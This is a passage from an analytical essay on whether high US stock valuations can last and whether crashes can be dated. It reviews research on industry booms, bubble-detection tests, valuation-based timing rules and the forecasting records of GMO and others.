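A recession is a quicker test of profit margins. If they recover fully afterwards, the gains probably don't depend on boom conditions. Margins recovered after the recessions of 2008 and 2020, but interest rates were very low both times. GMO calculated in 2017 that a return to the debt levels and real interest rates of the years before 1997, when real rates were about 2 percentage points higher, would wipe out 80% of the increase in margins. Since 2017, the real yield on ten-year Treasuries has risen by more than 2 points, to 2.86% in September 2026, but profits have kept growing, partly because companies replace their low-interest debt only gradually. The next recession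 will therefore be a harder test than the last two.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that margins have an 80% chance of recovering from that recession if the baseline has risen and a 40% chance if it hasn't. A forecaster who initially gives the new baseline a 60% chance should raise that to 75% if margins recover and lower it to 33% if they don't. The forecaster could then learn as much from a single recession as from many more years of high prices.

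Investor psychology complicates this test. GMO's *Why Are Stock Market Prices So High?* (2017) argues that price-earnings ratios mostly reflect how comfortable investors feel about current conditions, above all high profit margins and low, stable inflation. Later events fit this reasonably well, as the CAPE fell when inflation surged in 2022 and recovered when inflation eased. If this is right, the ratio can stay high for as long as conditions are good, without a permanent change in its normal level. A fall in margins would then hurt shareholders twice, since companies would earn less and investors would pay less for each dollar of earnings.

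A forecaster can test explanations for a new normal without waiting by comparing countries. Most rich countries had low interest rates, ageing populations and stable inflation in 2017, so these conditions should have raised valuations in all of them. Advisor Perspectives gave CAPEs of 20 for Canada, 19 for Germany and 14 for the UK, all near their own historical norms, compared with 32 for the United States. Interest rates were even lower in Europe than in the United States. This is strong evidence that worldwide causes alone don't explain the high US ratio.

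It is weaker evidence against Grantham, whose explanation relied on the brands and market power of American companies. Arnott and colleagues also found that the CAPE predicted ten-year returns in most of the twelve markets they studied, although each market had its own normal level. If normal levels can differ so much between countries, one country's level can presumably also change. But an American new normal that depends on a few dominant companies lasts only while they stay dominant, and those companies are now competing with one another in AI.

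## Can other signals date the turn?

A valuation ratio can stay high for decades, so forecasters have looked for signals that change faster. Some economists study how much prices have risen and whether the rise is speeding up, while others study household and corporate debt. The best-known study of large price rises responds to Fama's objection that nobody has found a rule for identifying bubbles in advance.

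### Forty industry booms

Greenwood and colleagues divided US shares into 48 industries and looked for run-ups between 1928 and 2012. To qualify, an industry's shares had to return at least 100% in two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases. The industry then crashed in 21 of them, with a crash defined as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the two years after the run-up qualified.

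Fama was right about the average. The industries returned 7% in the first year after the signal and 0% over two years, no worse than the market. But the two-year average combines 21 industries that lost 42% on average with 19 that gained 46%.

The next table shows how the odds changed with the size of the run-up. A "further boom" means the shares beat Treasury bills by at least 40% over the next two years.

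| Two-year gain, both in total and relative to the market | US cases | Crash within two years | Further boom | Cases abroad | Crash within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | – | 14% | – | – | 24% |
| At least 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| At least 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% | 153 | 42% |
| At least 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% | 107 | 50% |
| At least 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% | 74 | 53% |
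| At least 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% | 51 | 67% |

Larger run-ups made a crash much more likely but did not raise the chance of a further boom. Volatility explains little of this, because industries with a run-up crashed far more often than equally volatile industries without one. The pattern is weaker abroad, where crashes are more common to begin with and a run-up of 100% only doubled the risk of a crash.

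In the 21 US crashes, prices peaked an average of six months after the signal, at 30% above their level when it appeared. Four industries peaked in the same month as the signal. After its signal in March 1999, computer hardware rose another 113% over 17 months before losing 68%. Precious metals stocks more than doubled in the nine months after their December 1979 signal and then crashed, but shareholders were still up 9% two years after the signal.

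Even someone who knew a crash was coming could have lost money by betting on it. In nine of the 21 cases, the crash began within three months of the signal, and after a year the shares had lost 41% on average. In the other twelve, they were up 22% after a year. After two years the timing mattered much less, with average losses of 49% in the first group and 37% in the second.

### Which booms crashed

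Greenwood and colleagues then asked whether the booms that crashed had looked different beforehand. One of their measures, acceleration, is the two-year return minus the first year's return. A price that rises from 100 to 200 in the first year and to 250 in the second has an acceleration of 50 percentage points, while one that rises from 100 to 120 and then to 250 has an acceleration of 130 points, although the total gain is the same.

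| US average at the time of the signal | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 123 points | 91 points |
| Change in volatility rank over the past year (out of 100) | +9 | −3 |
| Lead of newer companies (equal-weighted minus age-weighted return) | +5 points | −2 points |
| Companies that issued at least 5% new shares in the past year | 34% | 22% |
| CAPE of the whole market | 25.5 | 19.1 |
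| Share turnover rank (out of 100) | 67 | 70 |
| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |

The first five features and a high price relative to the companies' book value helped to identify the booms that would crash. Heavy trading, which people often treat as a sign of mania, did not help, because turnover was just as high in the booms that continued. Sales growth did not help much either.

With eleven features and only 40 cases, some are bound to look useful by chance. Only acceleration passes the strictest correction for this at the 10% level. Six features pass a looser correction, which accepts that about a tenth of the findings will be false. Even by that standard, none of the features predicted how a US industry would do relative to the market over the next two years. Several did predict the industry's total return, because the whole market tended to do badly when these booms ended. In the 21 crash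 cases, the US market lost an average of 13% over two years. A boom in one industry can therefore be a warning about other shares too.

The 40 cases are also far from independent. The 21 crashes come from about eight periods, with five from 1999 and 2000. If the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 53% crash rate would run from about 37% to 67%, and the clustering makes the true interval wider.

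The number of crashes also depends on the two-year limit. Six industries with signals between November 1965 and November 1967 count as survivors, while two with signals in May 1968 count as crashes. The market reached its low in May 1970, within two years of only the later signals. With a three-year limit, some of the six might have counted as crashes.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the study with data up to 2024 and with a separate set of industries from 1871 to 1938. They found 48 booms in the first set and 52 in the second, and in both sets prices were roughly flat on average afterwards. But among industries whose prices had doubled within a single year, both crashes and further booms became more likely. If that pattern is general, a run-up mainly shows that large moves in either direction have become more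 likely.

### Whole markets

Industries crash more often than whole markets, so the 53% doesn't apply to an index such as the S&P 500. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) covers 41 national markets from 1900 to 2014, including some that wars and revolutions closed.

| | After doubling in one year (72 cases) | After doubling in three years (460 cases) | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled in the next year | 8.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
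| Halved in the next year | 4.2% | 4.6% | 2.2% |
| At least twice as high after five years | 26.4% | 21.7% | 25.7% |
| Half as high or lower after five years | 15.3% | 10.4% | 6.3% |

A boom roughly doubled the risk that a market would lose half its value, but a market that had doubled was still more likely to double again within five years than to halve. Only three markets halved in the year after they had doubled in a single year: Austria in 1924, Argentina in 1977 and Poland in 1994.

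Goetzmann finds lower odds of a crash partly because he compares the price five years later with the price at the end of the boom. A market that rises another 60% and then loses half its value ends up only 20% lower, so he doesn't count it as having halved. Greenwood and colleagues would count that fall as a crash. Goetzmann's figures are better for judging whether a seller could later buy back much more cheaply, and they make selling after a boom look unattractive.

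One early price rise took much longer than five years to reverse. In 1602, shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a Genoese financial institution, doubled in price and their yield fell from 3% to 1.5%. The price did not return to its old level until 1683.

Goetzmann and colleagues counted 394 months since 1792 in which US stock prices had risen by at least 50% over the previous three years. After 144 of those months (37%), prices rose by another 50% within five years, and after 50 (13%) they lost the whole gain. In early December 2026, the S&P 500 was about 60% higher than three years before. Losing that whole gain would take it back to about 4,570.

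These counts overlap heavily because one long boom can supply dozens of months. They are also less reassuring after the largest booms. For prices that doubled in three years, Goetzmann and colleagues count ten full reversals within five years and only seven further doublings, although they write that further booms were more common than reversals at every threshold for three-year gains.

### Tests for explosive prices

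Another approach looks at the pattern of a price rise instead of its size. Phillips, Wu and Yu (2011), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, test whether prices are growing at an ever faster rate. In simplified form, they estimate:

***x*ₜ = *μ* + *δ* × *x*ₜ₋₁ + *ε*ₜ**

Here *x* is the logarithm of the price, *μ* is a constant and *ε* is random noise. The full version adds recent price changes to the right-hand side. If *δ* is 1, the price follows a random walk, and if *δ* is greater than 1, it is explosive. A price that rises by 1% every month isn't explosive, because its logarithm increases in a straight line. With *δ* = 1.02, the growth rate increases by 2% a month, so growth of 1% a month becomes 2% after about three years.

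The economists re-estimate the equation every month with the data available by then. They date the start of the boom to the first month in which the evidence for *δ* > 1 passes a critical value, and the end to the month in which it falls back below that value. They run the same test on dividends, since explosive dividends could justify explosive prices.

Earlier tests examined the whole record at once and found no bubble in US shares between 1871 and 1986. In 1991, the economist George Evans showed that such tests can miss bubbles that repeatedly grow and collapse, because the full series can look like an ordinary random walk.

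The earlier version of the Nasdaq study, Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), dated the start of the boom to June 1995, a year and a half before Greenspan's "irrational exuberance" speech and 57 months before the Nasdaq's peak. The index stood at about 930 at the end of June 1995 and then rose more than fivefold. Even at its low of 1,114 in October 2002, it was above its June 1995 level, so anyone who sold at the start date never had a chance to buy back at a lower price. After inflation, the two levels were about equal.

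The end date in the same version is August 2001. By then the Nasdaq had already lost about 64% of its peak value.

An explosive price isn't proof of a bubble either. Phillips and colleagues show that a changing discount rate can make prices explosive without any speculation. With a 5% critical value, a pure random walk also tests as explosive about 5% of the time, so false alarms are likely when someone repeats the test every month for decades.

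An old boom and crash in the data can also hide a new boom. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, deal with this by varying the first month of the data as well as the last. Their version finds the well-known booms in the S&P 500's long history, whereas the earlier method finds far fewer. Kurozumi and Skrobotov (2022), in *On the asymptotic behavior of bubble date estimators*, describe how to date a boom more accurately by choosing the start and end dates that make the equation's errors smallest. This helps historians more than investors, because the calculation needs data from after the collapse.

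### A model that names the end date

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, went further and tried to predict when a bubble will end. The log-periodic model assumes that investors imitate one another, so prices rise faster and faster, with swings that become shorter as the end approaches. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market*, a paper that Sornette co-wrote, give the equation:

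**ln *p* = *A* + *B* × *x*^*m* + *C* × *x*^*m* × cos(*ω* × ln *x* + *φ*)**

In this equation, *p* is the price and *x* is the time left until the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end. *A* is the logarithm of the price at that moment. The second term, with *B* below 0 and *m* between 0 and 1, describes the accelerating rise, and the third term adds the swings.

If *m* is 0.5, *B* is −1, *x* is in years and there are no swings, the price rises by 51% between two years and one year before the critical time, by 65% in the next nine months, and by another 65% in the last three. The swings also speed up. If *ω* is 10 and one high comes twelve months before the critical time, the next come about 6.4, 3.4 and 1.8 months before it. An analyst estimates the critical time by fitting the curve to past prices. At that time, prices may crash, but they may also level off or decline slowly.

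Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou analysed Chinese shares in September 2007 and predicted that the bubble would end in early 2008. When Sornette presented the forecast to hedge fund managers in Stockholm on 18 October, they replied that the Chinese government would not allow a slump before the Beijing Olympics. Shanghai's main index had peaked two days earlier. An index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong peaked on 2 November and had fallen 77% a year later. Sornette and Zhou were right that a collapse was near, but anyone who waited until early 2008 to sell would have lost a lot of money.

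On 10 July 2009, Sornette's group and analysts at the bank BNP Paribas Fortis published a second, more precise forecast. It gave a 60% chance that the new Chinese boom would end between 17 and 27 July, and an 80% chance that it would end between 10 July and 10 August. Shanghai's index peaked on 4 August and lost 22% that month. The peak was outside the narrower window but inside the wider one, which is a good result for a forecast made less than four weeks earlier.

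Jiang and colleagues also list successful forecasts for British housing in 2004, American housing in 2006 and oil in 2008. The British case is doubtful. House price growth slowed in 2004, but prices kept rising until 2007, by roughly another fifth. Because the model allows a bubble to end without a fall in prices, it is hard to say what would count as a failed forecast.

In 2002, Sornette and Zhou predicted that US shares would continue to decline in a log-periodic pattern, but the market soon recovered. The economists Thomas Lux and Barkley Rosser criticised the method after this failure. Jiang and colleagues reply that predicting how long a decline will last differs from predicting when a bubble will end. The distinction is reasonable, but it also excludes the method's best-known failure from its record.

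Overfitting is a more basic problem. The equation has seven adjustable numbers (*A*, *B*, *C*, *m*, *ω*, *φ* and the critical time), so it can follow many price series closely even if the theory behind it is wrong. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that any model can be fitted to any data, so they repeat the fit over different periods and keep only results that meet certain conditions. For Shanghai in 2007, 72 of 124 fits with varying start dates met these conditions.

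One of these conditions requires the critical time to fall after the last day of data. Every fit that passes therefore predicts a future end to the boom, and if the boom continues, a new fit can give a later date. Measuring how often this happens would require a complete list of forecasts published in advance, including the false alarms, rather than a handful of successes.

### Credit booms

A boom financed with debt is more dangerous for the wider economy, because falling prices can bankrupt borrowers and then damage their banks. In *Predictable Financial Crises*, Greenwood, Hanson, Shleifer and Sørensen (2022) studied 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They looked for three-year periods in which business credit and share prices, or household credit and house prices, had both grown unusually fast.

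After such a period, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%. When neither credit nor prices had grown unusually fast, it was about 7%. If the risk is spread evenly over the three years, these figures correspond to about 16% and 2% a year.

This is a large difference, but it concerns the risk of banking crises, and shares can crash without one. The S&P 500 lost almost half its value in the technology crash of 2000–2002 without a US banking crisis. Low credit growth is therefore little assurance that shares won't fall. It gives more reason to hope that a fall won't lead to a crisis like that of 2008.

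### AI shares

The current boom in chip makers shows how these signals work. Greenwood and colleagues weight companies by market value, and Nvidia's rose from about $0.4 trillion in mid-2022 to $3 trillion in mid-2024, so their rule would almost certainly have given a signal for the industry by then. The PHLX chip index fell almost 40% between July 2024 and April 2025, but much less on the monthly figures that the study uses. Even after the falls of autumn 2026, the index was more than two and a half times its 2025 low. The 2024 signal would therefore join the 19 that were not followed by a crash within two years.

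A second signal may have come in 2026. By 3 December the chip index had roughly doubled in two years, while the S&P 500 had gained a little over a fifth. The chip index was much higher in September, before it fell more than 10% in both October and November, so it probably met or nearly met both of the study's conditions then.

If it did, the historical chance of a 40% fall within two years is about 53%, or roughly 31% in each year. The chance may be higher this time because the market's CAPE is about 40, compared with an average of only 25.5 at the time of the signal in the booms that crashed. But the same reasoning would have supported a warning in 2024, when the CAPE was already well above 30.

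The credit signal depends on how companies pay for data centres. Share prices have probably risen fast enough to meet the signal's first condition, but business debt would also have to grow unusually fast. The large technology companies paid for most of their early AI spending out of profits, so the risk of a banking crisis will increase if they borrow instead.

None of these signals reliably dates a fall. Run-ups and credit growth change the probability of a fall over the next two or three years. Tests for explosive prices date the start of a boom, sometimes years before its peak. Only the log-periodic model gives an end date, but its published record is too short and too selective to rely on.

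## Would selling when valuations are high have paid?

An investor can act on valuations without predicting when a crash will come, by holding fewer shares whenever the market is expensive. This rule would pay if, over several decades, the losses it avoided exceeded the gains it missed. To test it on past data, a researcher must choose a signal (usually the CAPE), a threshold for selling, and something to hold instead of shares.

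Like an out-of-sample forecast, a test of a selling rule must use only earlier data to set its threshold. If the rule is to sell when the CAPE is above its average for 1881 to 2010, an investor in 1925 would have needed 85 years of future prices to follow it.

### Switching between shares and cash

In 2006, Kenneth Fisher and Meir Statman tested a rule of holding only shares when the CAPE was below its median and only cash when it was above. By the end of 2002, $1 invested in 1871 had grown to $72,750 under this rule, compared with $67,672 for someone who always held shares. When they used the ordinary price-earnings ratio instead, it grew to $8,513. Fisher and Statman calculated both thresholds from the full record, and they doubted that anyone could have picked a reliable rule beforehand.

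*Long-Term Investors and Valuation-Based Asset Allocation* (Pfau, 2011) extended the data to January 2010 and added thresholds that investors could have known at the time.

| | Yearly return | Standard deviation | Return above cash per unit of risk | Largest fall (yearly data) | $1 from 1871 became |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in shares | 8.60% | 18.0% | 0.30 | 61% | $95,404 |
| CAPE rule, mean of full record | 9.11% | 13.9% | 0.37 | 21% | $183,618 |
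| CAPE rule, median of full record | 8.80% | 13.7% | 0.35 | 21% | $124,147 |
| CAPE rule, median up to that date | 8.59% | 13.8% | 0.34 | 24% | $94,866 |
| Half shares, half cash | 7.08% | 9.0% | 0.30 | 29% | $13,426 |

Using only information available at the time, the rule earned the same as shares with considerably less risk. It held shares only about half the time, so Pfau thinks it is fairest to compare it with a portfolio that is always half in shares. The rule ended with seven times as much money as that portfolio. These figures leave out taxes and trading costs. Pfau estimates that a cost of 1% per switch would have lowered the final amount by about 30%.

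Pfau criticises Fisher and Statman for stopping in 2002, when the market had only recently been at record valuations. But ending in January 2010, soon after a crash, favours the rule. An investor who followed it had been in cash since the start of 1989 and was well behind by the late 1990s. The crash of 2008 then brought the two strategies level.

The CAPE was above its median again in January 2010 and has stayed there, so the rule would have kept the investor in cash ever since. By early December 2026, the $95,404 in shares would have grown to about $850,000, and the $94,866 under the rule to only about $125,000. The half-and-half portfolio, Pfau's preferred benchmark, would be worth about $48,000. The rule still beats that benchmark over the whole period, but an investor who followed it would now have about a seventh as much as one who held shares throughout.

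Pfau also tested milder rules. Under one, an investor who kept half the money in shares when the market was expensive, instead of none, had $122,140 by 2010, more than someone who always held shares. Updated in the same way, that total becomes roughly $435,000, about half of what shares alone would have produced.

Another version follows Graham and Dodd's advice to act only when prices are far from normal. It holds 50% in shares, but 25% if the CAPE is more than a third above its median and 75% if it is more than a third below. For people who saved over 30 years, this strategy did at least as well as a fixed 50% in 99 of 110 periods. However, the periods overlap heavily, and the data contain only four separate 30-year periods. The 11 periods in which it did worse all ended between 1997 and 2007.

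### A gradual rule

In *Market Timing*, Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney (2017) asked why valuations seem to predict returns so well but help investors so little. In the historical data, returns over the next ten years were poor when the starting CAPE was high and good when it was low. The pattern was still there, but less convincing, when they compared each CAPE only with the previous 60 years.

Hoffstein, an investment manager who reviewed the paper, points out that such a sort isn't an investment strategy. The average includes overlapping ten-year periods, so two that start a year apart, both when stocks are cheap, are both counted. But an investor who has put everything into the first has no money left for the second.

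The three economists therefore tested a rule that an investor could have followed every month:

**percentage in shares = 100% + (median CAPE − current CAPE) / (95th percentile − 5th percentile)**

The median and percentiles come from the previous 60 years. A CAPE outside the two percentiles counts as the nearer one, and the allocation to shares must stay between 50% and 150%. (Hoffstein's summary reverses the subtraction, which would mean buying more as shares became more expensive.) If the median is 16 and the percentiles are 9 and 26, a CAPE of 21 gives 71% in shares. A CAPE of 40 counts as 26, which gives 41%, so the investor holds the 50% minimum.

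The rule allows borrowing to hold more than 100% in shares, so it can profit from cheap markets as well as avoid expensive ones. Even so, it added little, particularly in the second half of the 20th century. The CAPE had drifted upwards, so shares usually looked expensive compared with the previous 60 years, and the rule held an average of only 89% in shares after 1958. If shares earn 6 percentage points a year more than cash, holding 89% instead of 100% lowers returns by about 0.7 points a year, regardless of timing.

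When the economists raised the average holding to 100%, the results improved. Much of the failure therefore came from owning too few shares, not from buying and selling at the wrong moments. But an investor in 1958 could not have made this correction without knowing in advance how far the CAPE would drift.

### Why other tests found nothing

Alpha Architect tested a rule that holds the S&P 500 when the CAPE is below its average and ten-year government bonds otherwise. Between 1937 and 2015, the rule reduced volatility a little, but it had a lower return than the S&P 500 and a lower return per unit of risk. It failed whether the average covered the past ten years or all earlier data. Rules based on five other valuation measures did about as well as holding shares between 1970 and 2013.

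The choice of period probably explains much of the disagreement with Pfau. Alpha Architect's test starts in 1937, so it leaves out the crash of 1929–1932, when a valuation rule was most useful. Pfau's data include that crash, and the rule's biggest advantage there was reducing the largest fall from 61% to 24%. Pfau also compared the rule with a half-and-half portfolio and gave more weight to avoiding losses, as a cautious investor would. An investor who can tolerate large falls and wants the highest final amount has much less reason to use the rule.

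### Waiting for the trend to turn

Markets usually become expensive because prices have been rising, and rising prices tend to keep rising for a while (momentum). An investor who follows a valuation rule therefore often sells while prices are still going up. Asness and colleagues found that their rule did better over the full period when they combined it with momentum. In a simple combination, the investor might hold 40 percentage points less in shares when the market is expensive and 40 points more when the trend is rising. The two adjustments cancel out, so the investor stays fully invested until the trend turns.

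According to Hoffstein, the gain from selling when valuations were high was fairly small, and part of it may have come from holding more shares after the 1960s. Smoothing the valuation signal over two to five years also helped. The economists advised timing the market only a little.

Alpha Architect got much better results from the trend alone than from any valuation measure. Its trend rule compares the index with its 12-month average. An investor applying such a rule to month-end S&P 500 prices would have sold at 1,429 in October 2000 and bought back at 917 in April 2003, 36% lower. But the same investor would also have sold at 2,954 in February 2020 and bought back at 3,044 in May, after the market had crashed and recovered. Investors who follow a trend rule never sell at the peak, and the rule can easily cost them money in a short crash.

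### GMO before and after 2000

Unlike simulated investors, real clients lose patience. Grantham's firm, GMO, stopped owning Japanese shares in the late 1980s, when they made up 45% of its benchmark for foreign shares. In a podcast interview, Morningstar's *Jeremy Grantham* (2026), he recalled that the price-earnings ratio of Japanese shares then rose from 45 to 65 and the firm trailed its benchmark by about 10 percentage points a year for three years. No client left over this, because foreign shares were still beating American ones.

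During the technology boom, GMO trailed by only 6 to 6.5 percentage points a year for two and a half years, but this time clients could see their neighbours getting rich. Bloomberg's *Grantham’s ‘Horrifically Early’ Calls Challenge GMO* (2010) reported that Grantham had been bearish since 1997 and that the firm's assets fell 45% in the late 1990s. In *GMO’s Grantham bets against irrational markets* (2012), Grantham said he had been two to three years too early.

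Selling a year earlier or later made a large difference. The next table compares an investor who moved from the S&P 500 into Treasury bills with one who stayed in stocks, counting dividends and interest.

| Sold at the end of | Position at the end of 1999 | Position at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 44% behind | level |
| 1997 | 29% behind | 26% ahead |

Clients who left GMO for technology funds in 1999 had already endured weaker returns while the firm waited for the market to fall, and they then missed the benefit when it fell. Those who stayed did well. GMO's assets grew almost fivefold in the following decade, to $107 billion, according to Bloomberg.

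The forecasts behind these decisions are public. GMO assumes that valuations and profit margins return to normal over a fixed period, originally ten years and later seven. The shorter period makes the forecasts more extreme, because a 40% fall in the valuation ratio lowers returns by 5.0% a year if it happens over ten years and 7.0% a year if it happens over seven.

Grantham's *What a Decade* (2010) gives the results of the December 1999 forecast and a new forecast. Morningstar's *The Perpetual Headwind* describes the June 2007 forecast, and My Money Blog checked the July 2013 forecast. Eckett's *Everything looks expensive or horribly expensive* reports the forecasts from the ends of 2016 and 2017. All figures are for large US companies, per year and after inflation. The outcomes for 2007, 2009, 2016 and 2017 are calculated from the S&P 500's total return and consumer prices.

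| Forecast made in | Years covered | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1999 | 10 | −1.9% | −3.5% |
| June 2007 | 7 | a loss | about 4% |
| December 2009 | 7 | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| July 2013 | 7 | −2.1% | 9.9% |
| December 2016 | 7 | −3.1% | 9.6% |
| December 2017 | 7 | −4.4% | 9.9% |

The 1999 forecast was very accurate, but every later one in the table was too low, the last four by roughly 10 to 14 percentage points a year. In December 2009, GMO gave a range of 6.5 percentage points either side of its forecast, and the actual return fell outside that range. These errors are not independent, because the forecast periods overlap and the same rise in valuations made all the later forecasts too low.

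Even the 2007 forecast was wrong over seven years, although the market lost more than half its value within two years. An investor who sold because of it and bought back in early 2009 could have done very well. Grantham advised clients to buy in March 2009, but by July he thought shares were too expensive again, and the S&P 500 has since risen more than sevenfold.

GMO admitted in *Shades of 2000* (2019) that some of its funds had lagged for over ten years, compared with five in the 1990s, and that their total shortfall was approaching the one from that decade. In 2020, GMO cut its main fund's net holding of shares by almost half, to 25%, and the market kept rising. The fund's assets had fallen by more than half since 2015, to $6.6 billion, according to BloombergQuint's *Grantham’s Bear Market Call Tests Patience of GMO Fund Investors*. The next year, Bloomberg News reported that the fund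 had returned 2.2%, against 26% for the S&P 500. The fund aims to beat inflation by 5 percentage points, not to match the index, but it fell far short of that target too.

GMO's latest forecast, in *7-Year Asset Class Real Return Forecasts* (2026), is that shares in large US companies will lose 7.2% a year after inflation, or 4.2% a year if interest rates are low. At 7.2% a year, an investment in these shares would lose about 41% of its purchasing power by July 2033.

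### John Hussman and Tony Dye

John Hussman, a former economics professor, opened the Hussman Strategic Growth Fund in July 2000. The fund owns shares but uses options to offset some or all of its market risk when conditions look poor, largely because of high valuations. It gained during the dot-com crash and lost about 9% in 2008, when the S&P 500 lost 37% including dividends.

Hussman then missed most of the recovery. The fund lost money every year from 2012 to 2017, more than 40% in total, while the S&P 500 returned about 140%. Its assets shrank from over $6 billion to well under $1 billion. Hussman has partly blamed a decision in 2009 to make the fund's methods robust enough to withstand another Great Depression, so the losses are not a clean test of valuation. But an investor who follows a valuation signal can also go wrong in deciding what to do after it has failed for years.

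By the mid-1990s, Tony Dye, the chief investment officer of the British firm Phillips & Drew, thought shares were overpriced and kept unusually large amounts of pension money in cash. Clients left as prices rose, and Dye lost his job in early 2000, shortly before technology shares peaked. Britain's FTSE 100 index had already peaked at 6,930 on 30 December 1999. By March 2003 it had fallen to 3,287, lower than at any time in 1996, so clients who had kept their money in cash could buy back more cheaply even after waiting six or seven years.

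### The warnings people remember

Fama's point about selection also applies to Dye and Grantham, who are famous partly because a crash proved them right. Suppose 1,000 forecasters have no skill, and each year a random 10% of them predict a crash. If there are two crashes in a decade, about ten of the forecasters will have predicted both. Someone who predicts a crash every year will also have predicted both, but will have been wrong in the other eight years.

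Published forecasts have the same problem. Grantham's review of GMO's 1999 forecast put the odds of ranking eleven investments so well by luck at 1 in 550,000. A reader of CXO Advisory asked whether GMO had made other ten-year forecasts to compare with this one. The odds are also misleading because some of the ranking was easy. GMO forecast that inflation-protected government bonds, whose yield investors could look up, would return 4.3% a year after inflation, and they returned 4.9%. Bonds again did roughly as GMO forecast in December 2010, but US shares did far better than forecast and emerging-market shares far worse, according to My Money Blog.

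A timing rule can also look good because it was picked from many. Dimensional's *We Found 30 Timing Strategies that “Worked”—and 690 that Didn’t* tested 720 rules, and the best one beat its market by 5.5 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2022. That rule sold non-US shares when their price was high relative to book value. Changing a single setting, such as how often the investor could trade, cut the gain by more than half. If "worked" means passing the usual 5% test, about 36 of 720 independent rules would pass by chance. Dimensional has an interest in this result because it sells funds that stay invested. Also, only 60 of the rules used valuations to time a whole market.

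Grantham objects that people treat every claim that shares are overpriced as a prediction of an imminent crash. He told Morningstar that he has called shares overpriced dozens of times but has only twice told investors to get out at once, in July 2008 and January 2022. The S&P 500 fell another 44% after the first call and more than 20% after the second.

That score is impressive, but Grantham chose afterwards which warnings to count. In January 2021, he wrote in *Waiting for the Last Dance* that the bubble would probably burst by early summer at the latest. It lasted until January 2022, by which time the S&P 500 had risen more than 25%.

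## How should a forecast be made when the level is known but the date is not?

Forecasters who don't know when prices will fall can give probabilities for precisely defined events within fixed periods. If they left the date out of a warning like Grantham's, nothing could count against it, because a bubble that hasn't burst this year might always burst next year. For example, a forecaster might think on 4 December 2026 that US shares are very expensive but have no idea when they will fall.

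### Questions with a clear answer

The forecast "the bubble will burst" doesn't specify which prices must fall, how far, from what level or by when. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the current AI bubble burst before the next midterm elections* (2025), a question proposed for a forecasting site, defined a burst as a fall of at least 30% in "relevant equities such as Nvidia, Anthropic, etc.", although Anthropic, an AI company, had no listed shares at the time. By 20 November 2026 Nvidia had lost more than 40% since 6 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026), while the S&P 500 had only just entered a correction. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether the bubble had burst.

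The forecaster asks these questions instead:

- Will the S&P 500 close at least 20% below its highest close since 4 December 2026, by 4 December 2031?
- Will it close at least 40% below that high by the same date?
- Will $100 invested in the index on 4 December 2026, with dividends reinvested, buy less ten years later than $100 did at the start?

Small differences in the wording of a forecast question can decide its answer. On 7 April 2025 the S&P 500 briefly traded 20% below its record, according to *SPX Dip Into Bear Market Could Yield Tailwinds* (Schaeffer's Investment Research, 2025), but it never closed that low. *S&P 500 On Brink Of Bear Market* puts the fall of late 2018 at 19.8%, based on closing prices. A question should therefore specify intraday or closing prices, and it should also name its data source. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*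 (2026) gives the close on 4 December as 7,297.07, while 24/7 Wall St. gives 7,301.65.

A 20% fall from 7,297 would mean a close of 5,838. But if the index first climbed to 9,500, a 20% fall would mean a close of 7,600, and someone who had sold on 4 December would still have missed a gain. The first two questions are therefore about falls, and only the third is about whether shares were a bad investment.

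A forecasting question that compares only two dates can also miss a crash between them. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the change in the value of the S&P 500* (2025) compares the last close of 2026 with the last close of 2025, so the result would not show a spring crash if the index recovered by the end of the year.

### How often large falls have happened

The forecaster should find out how often such falls have happened in the past before considering anything special about the present. The next table uses Shiller's monthly average prices since 1881. It shows the percentage of starting months after which prices fell 20% or 40% below their highest level since that month. The top tenth contains the months with a CAPE above about 29.

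| Starting months | Size of fall | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Separate falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 14% | 42% | 63% | 22 |
| CAPE in top tenth | 20% | 18% | 58% | 95% | 3 |
| All | 40% | 2% | 9% | 17% | 6 |
| CAPE in top tenth | 40% | 0% | 13% | 36% | 2 |

A high CAPE has made little difference to the chance of a 20% fall within a year, but a large difference over five years. The five-year figure of 95% is less certain than it looks because it comes from only three falls, which began in 1929, 2000 and late 2021. The more than 100 starting months behind it mostly count those same falls repeatedly. Selling was also a mistake in some of those months. A forecaster who predicted in October 2017 that the market would fall 20% within five years was right, but the S&P 500 was still 46% higher in October 2022 than when the forecast was made.

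Monthly averages smooth out short crashes. Daily closes fell by about 45% between September and November 1929, but the monthly averages fell by only 34%, which explains the 0% in the table. The averages also miss falls of more than 20% in 1957, 1966, 1982 and 2020. Adding these four raises the overall chance of a 20% fall to about 16% within one year and 74% within five.

*How Likely is a Stock Market Crash?* (2025), an analysis by the investment firm Elm Wealth, counts a crash only when the market falls at least 30% below its starting level within twelve months. Over the past century, such crashes followed 7% of starting dates, spread over about ten episodes. When the CAPE was above 30, they followed 10% of starting dates, a difference Elm Wealth does not consider statistically significant.

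### Investors expect far more crashes

Since 1989, a survey started by Shiller has asked US investors to estimate the chance of a catastrophic crash, "like that of October 28, 1929 or October 19, 1987", within six months. The market fell about 13% on the first day and 20% on the second. Two such days in almost a century imply a chance of about 1% in any six months. But in July 2025, 60% of institutional investors and 70% of individuals put the chance at 10% or more.

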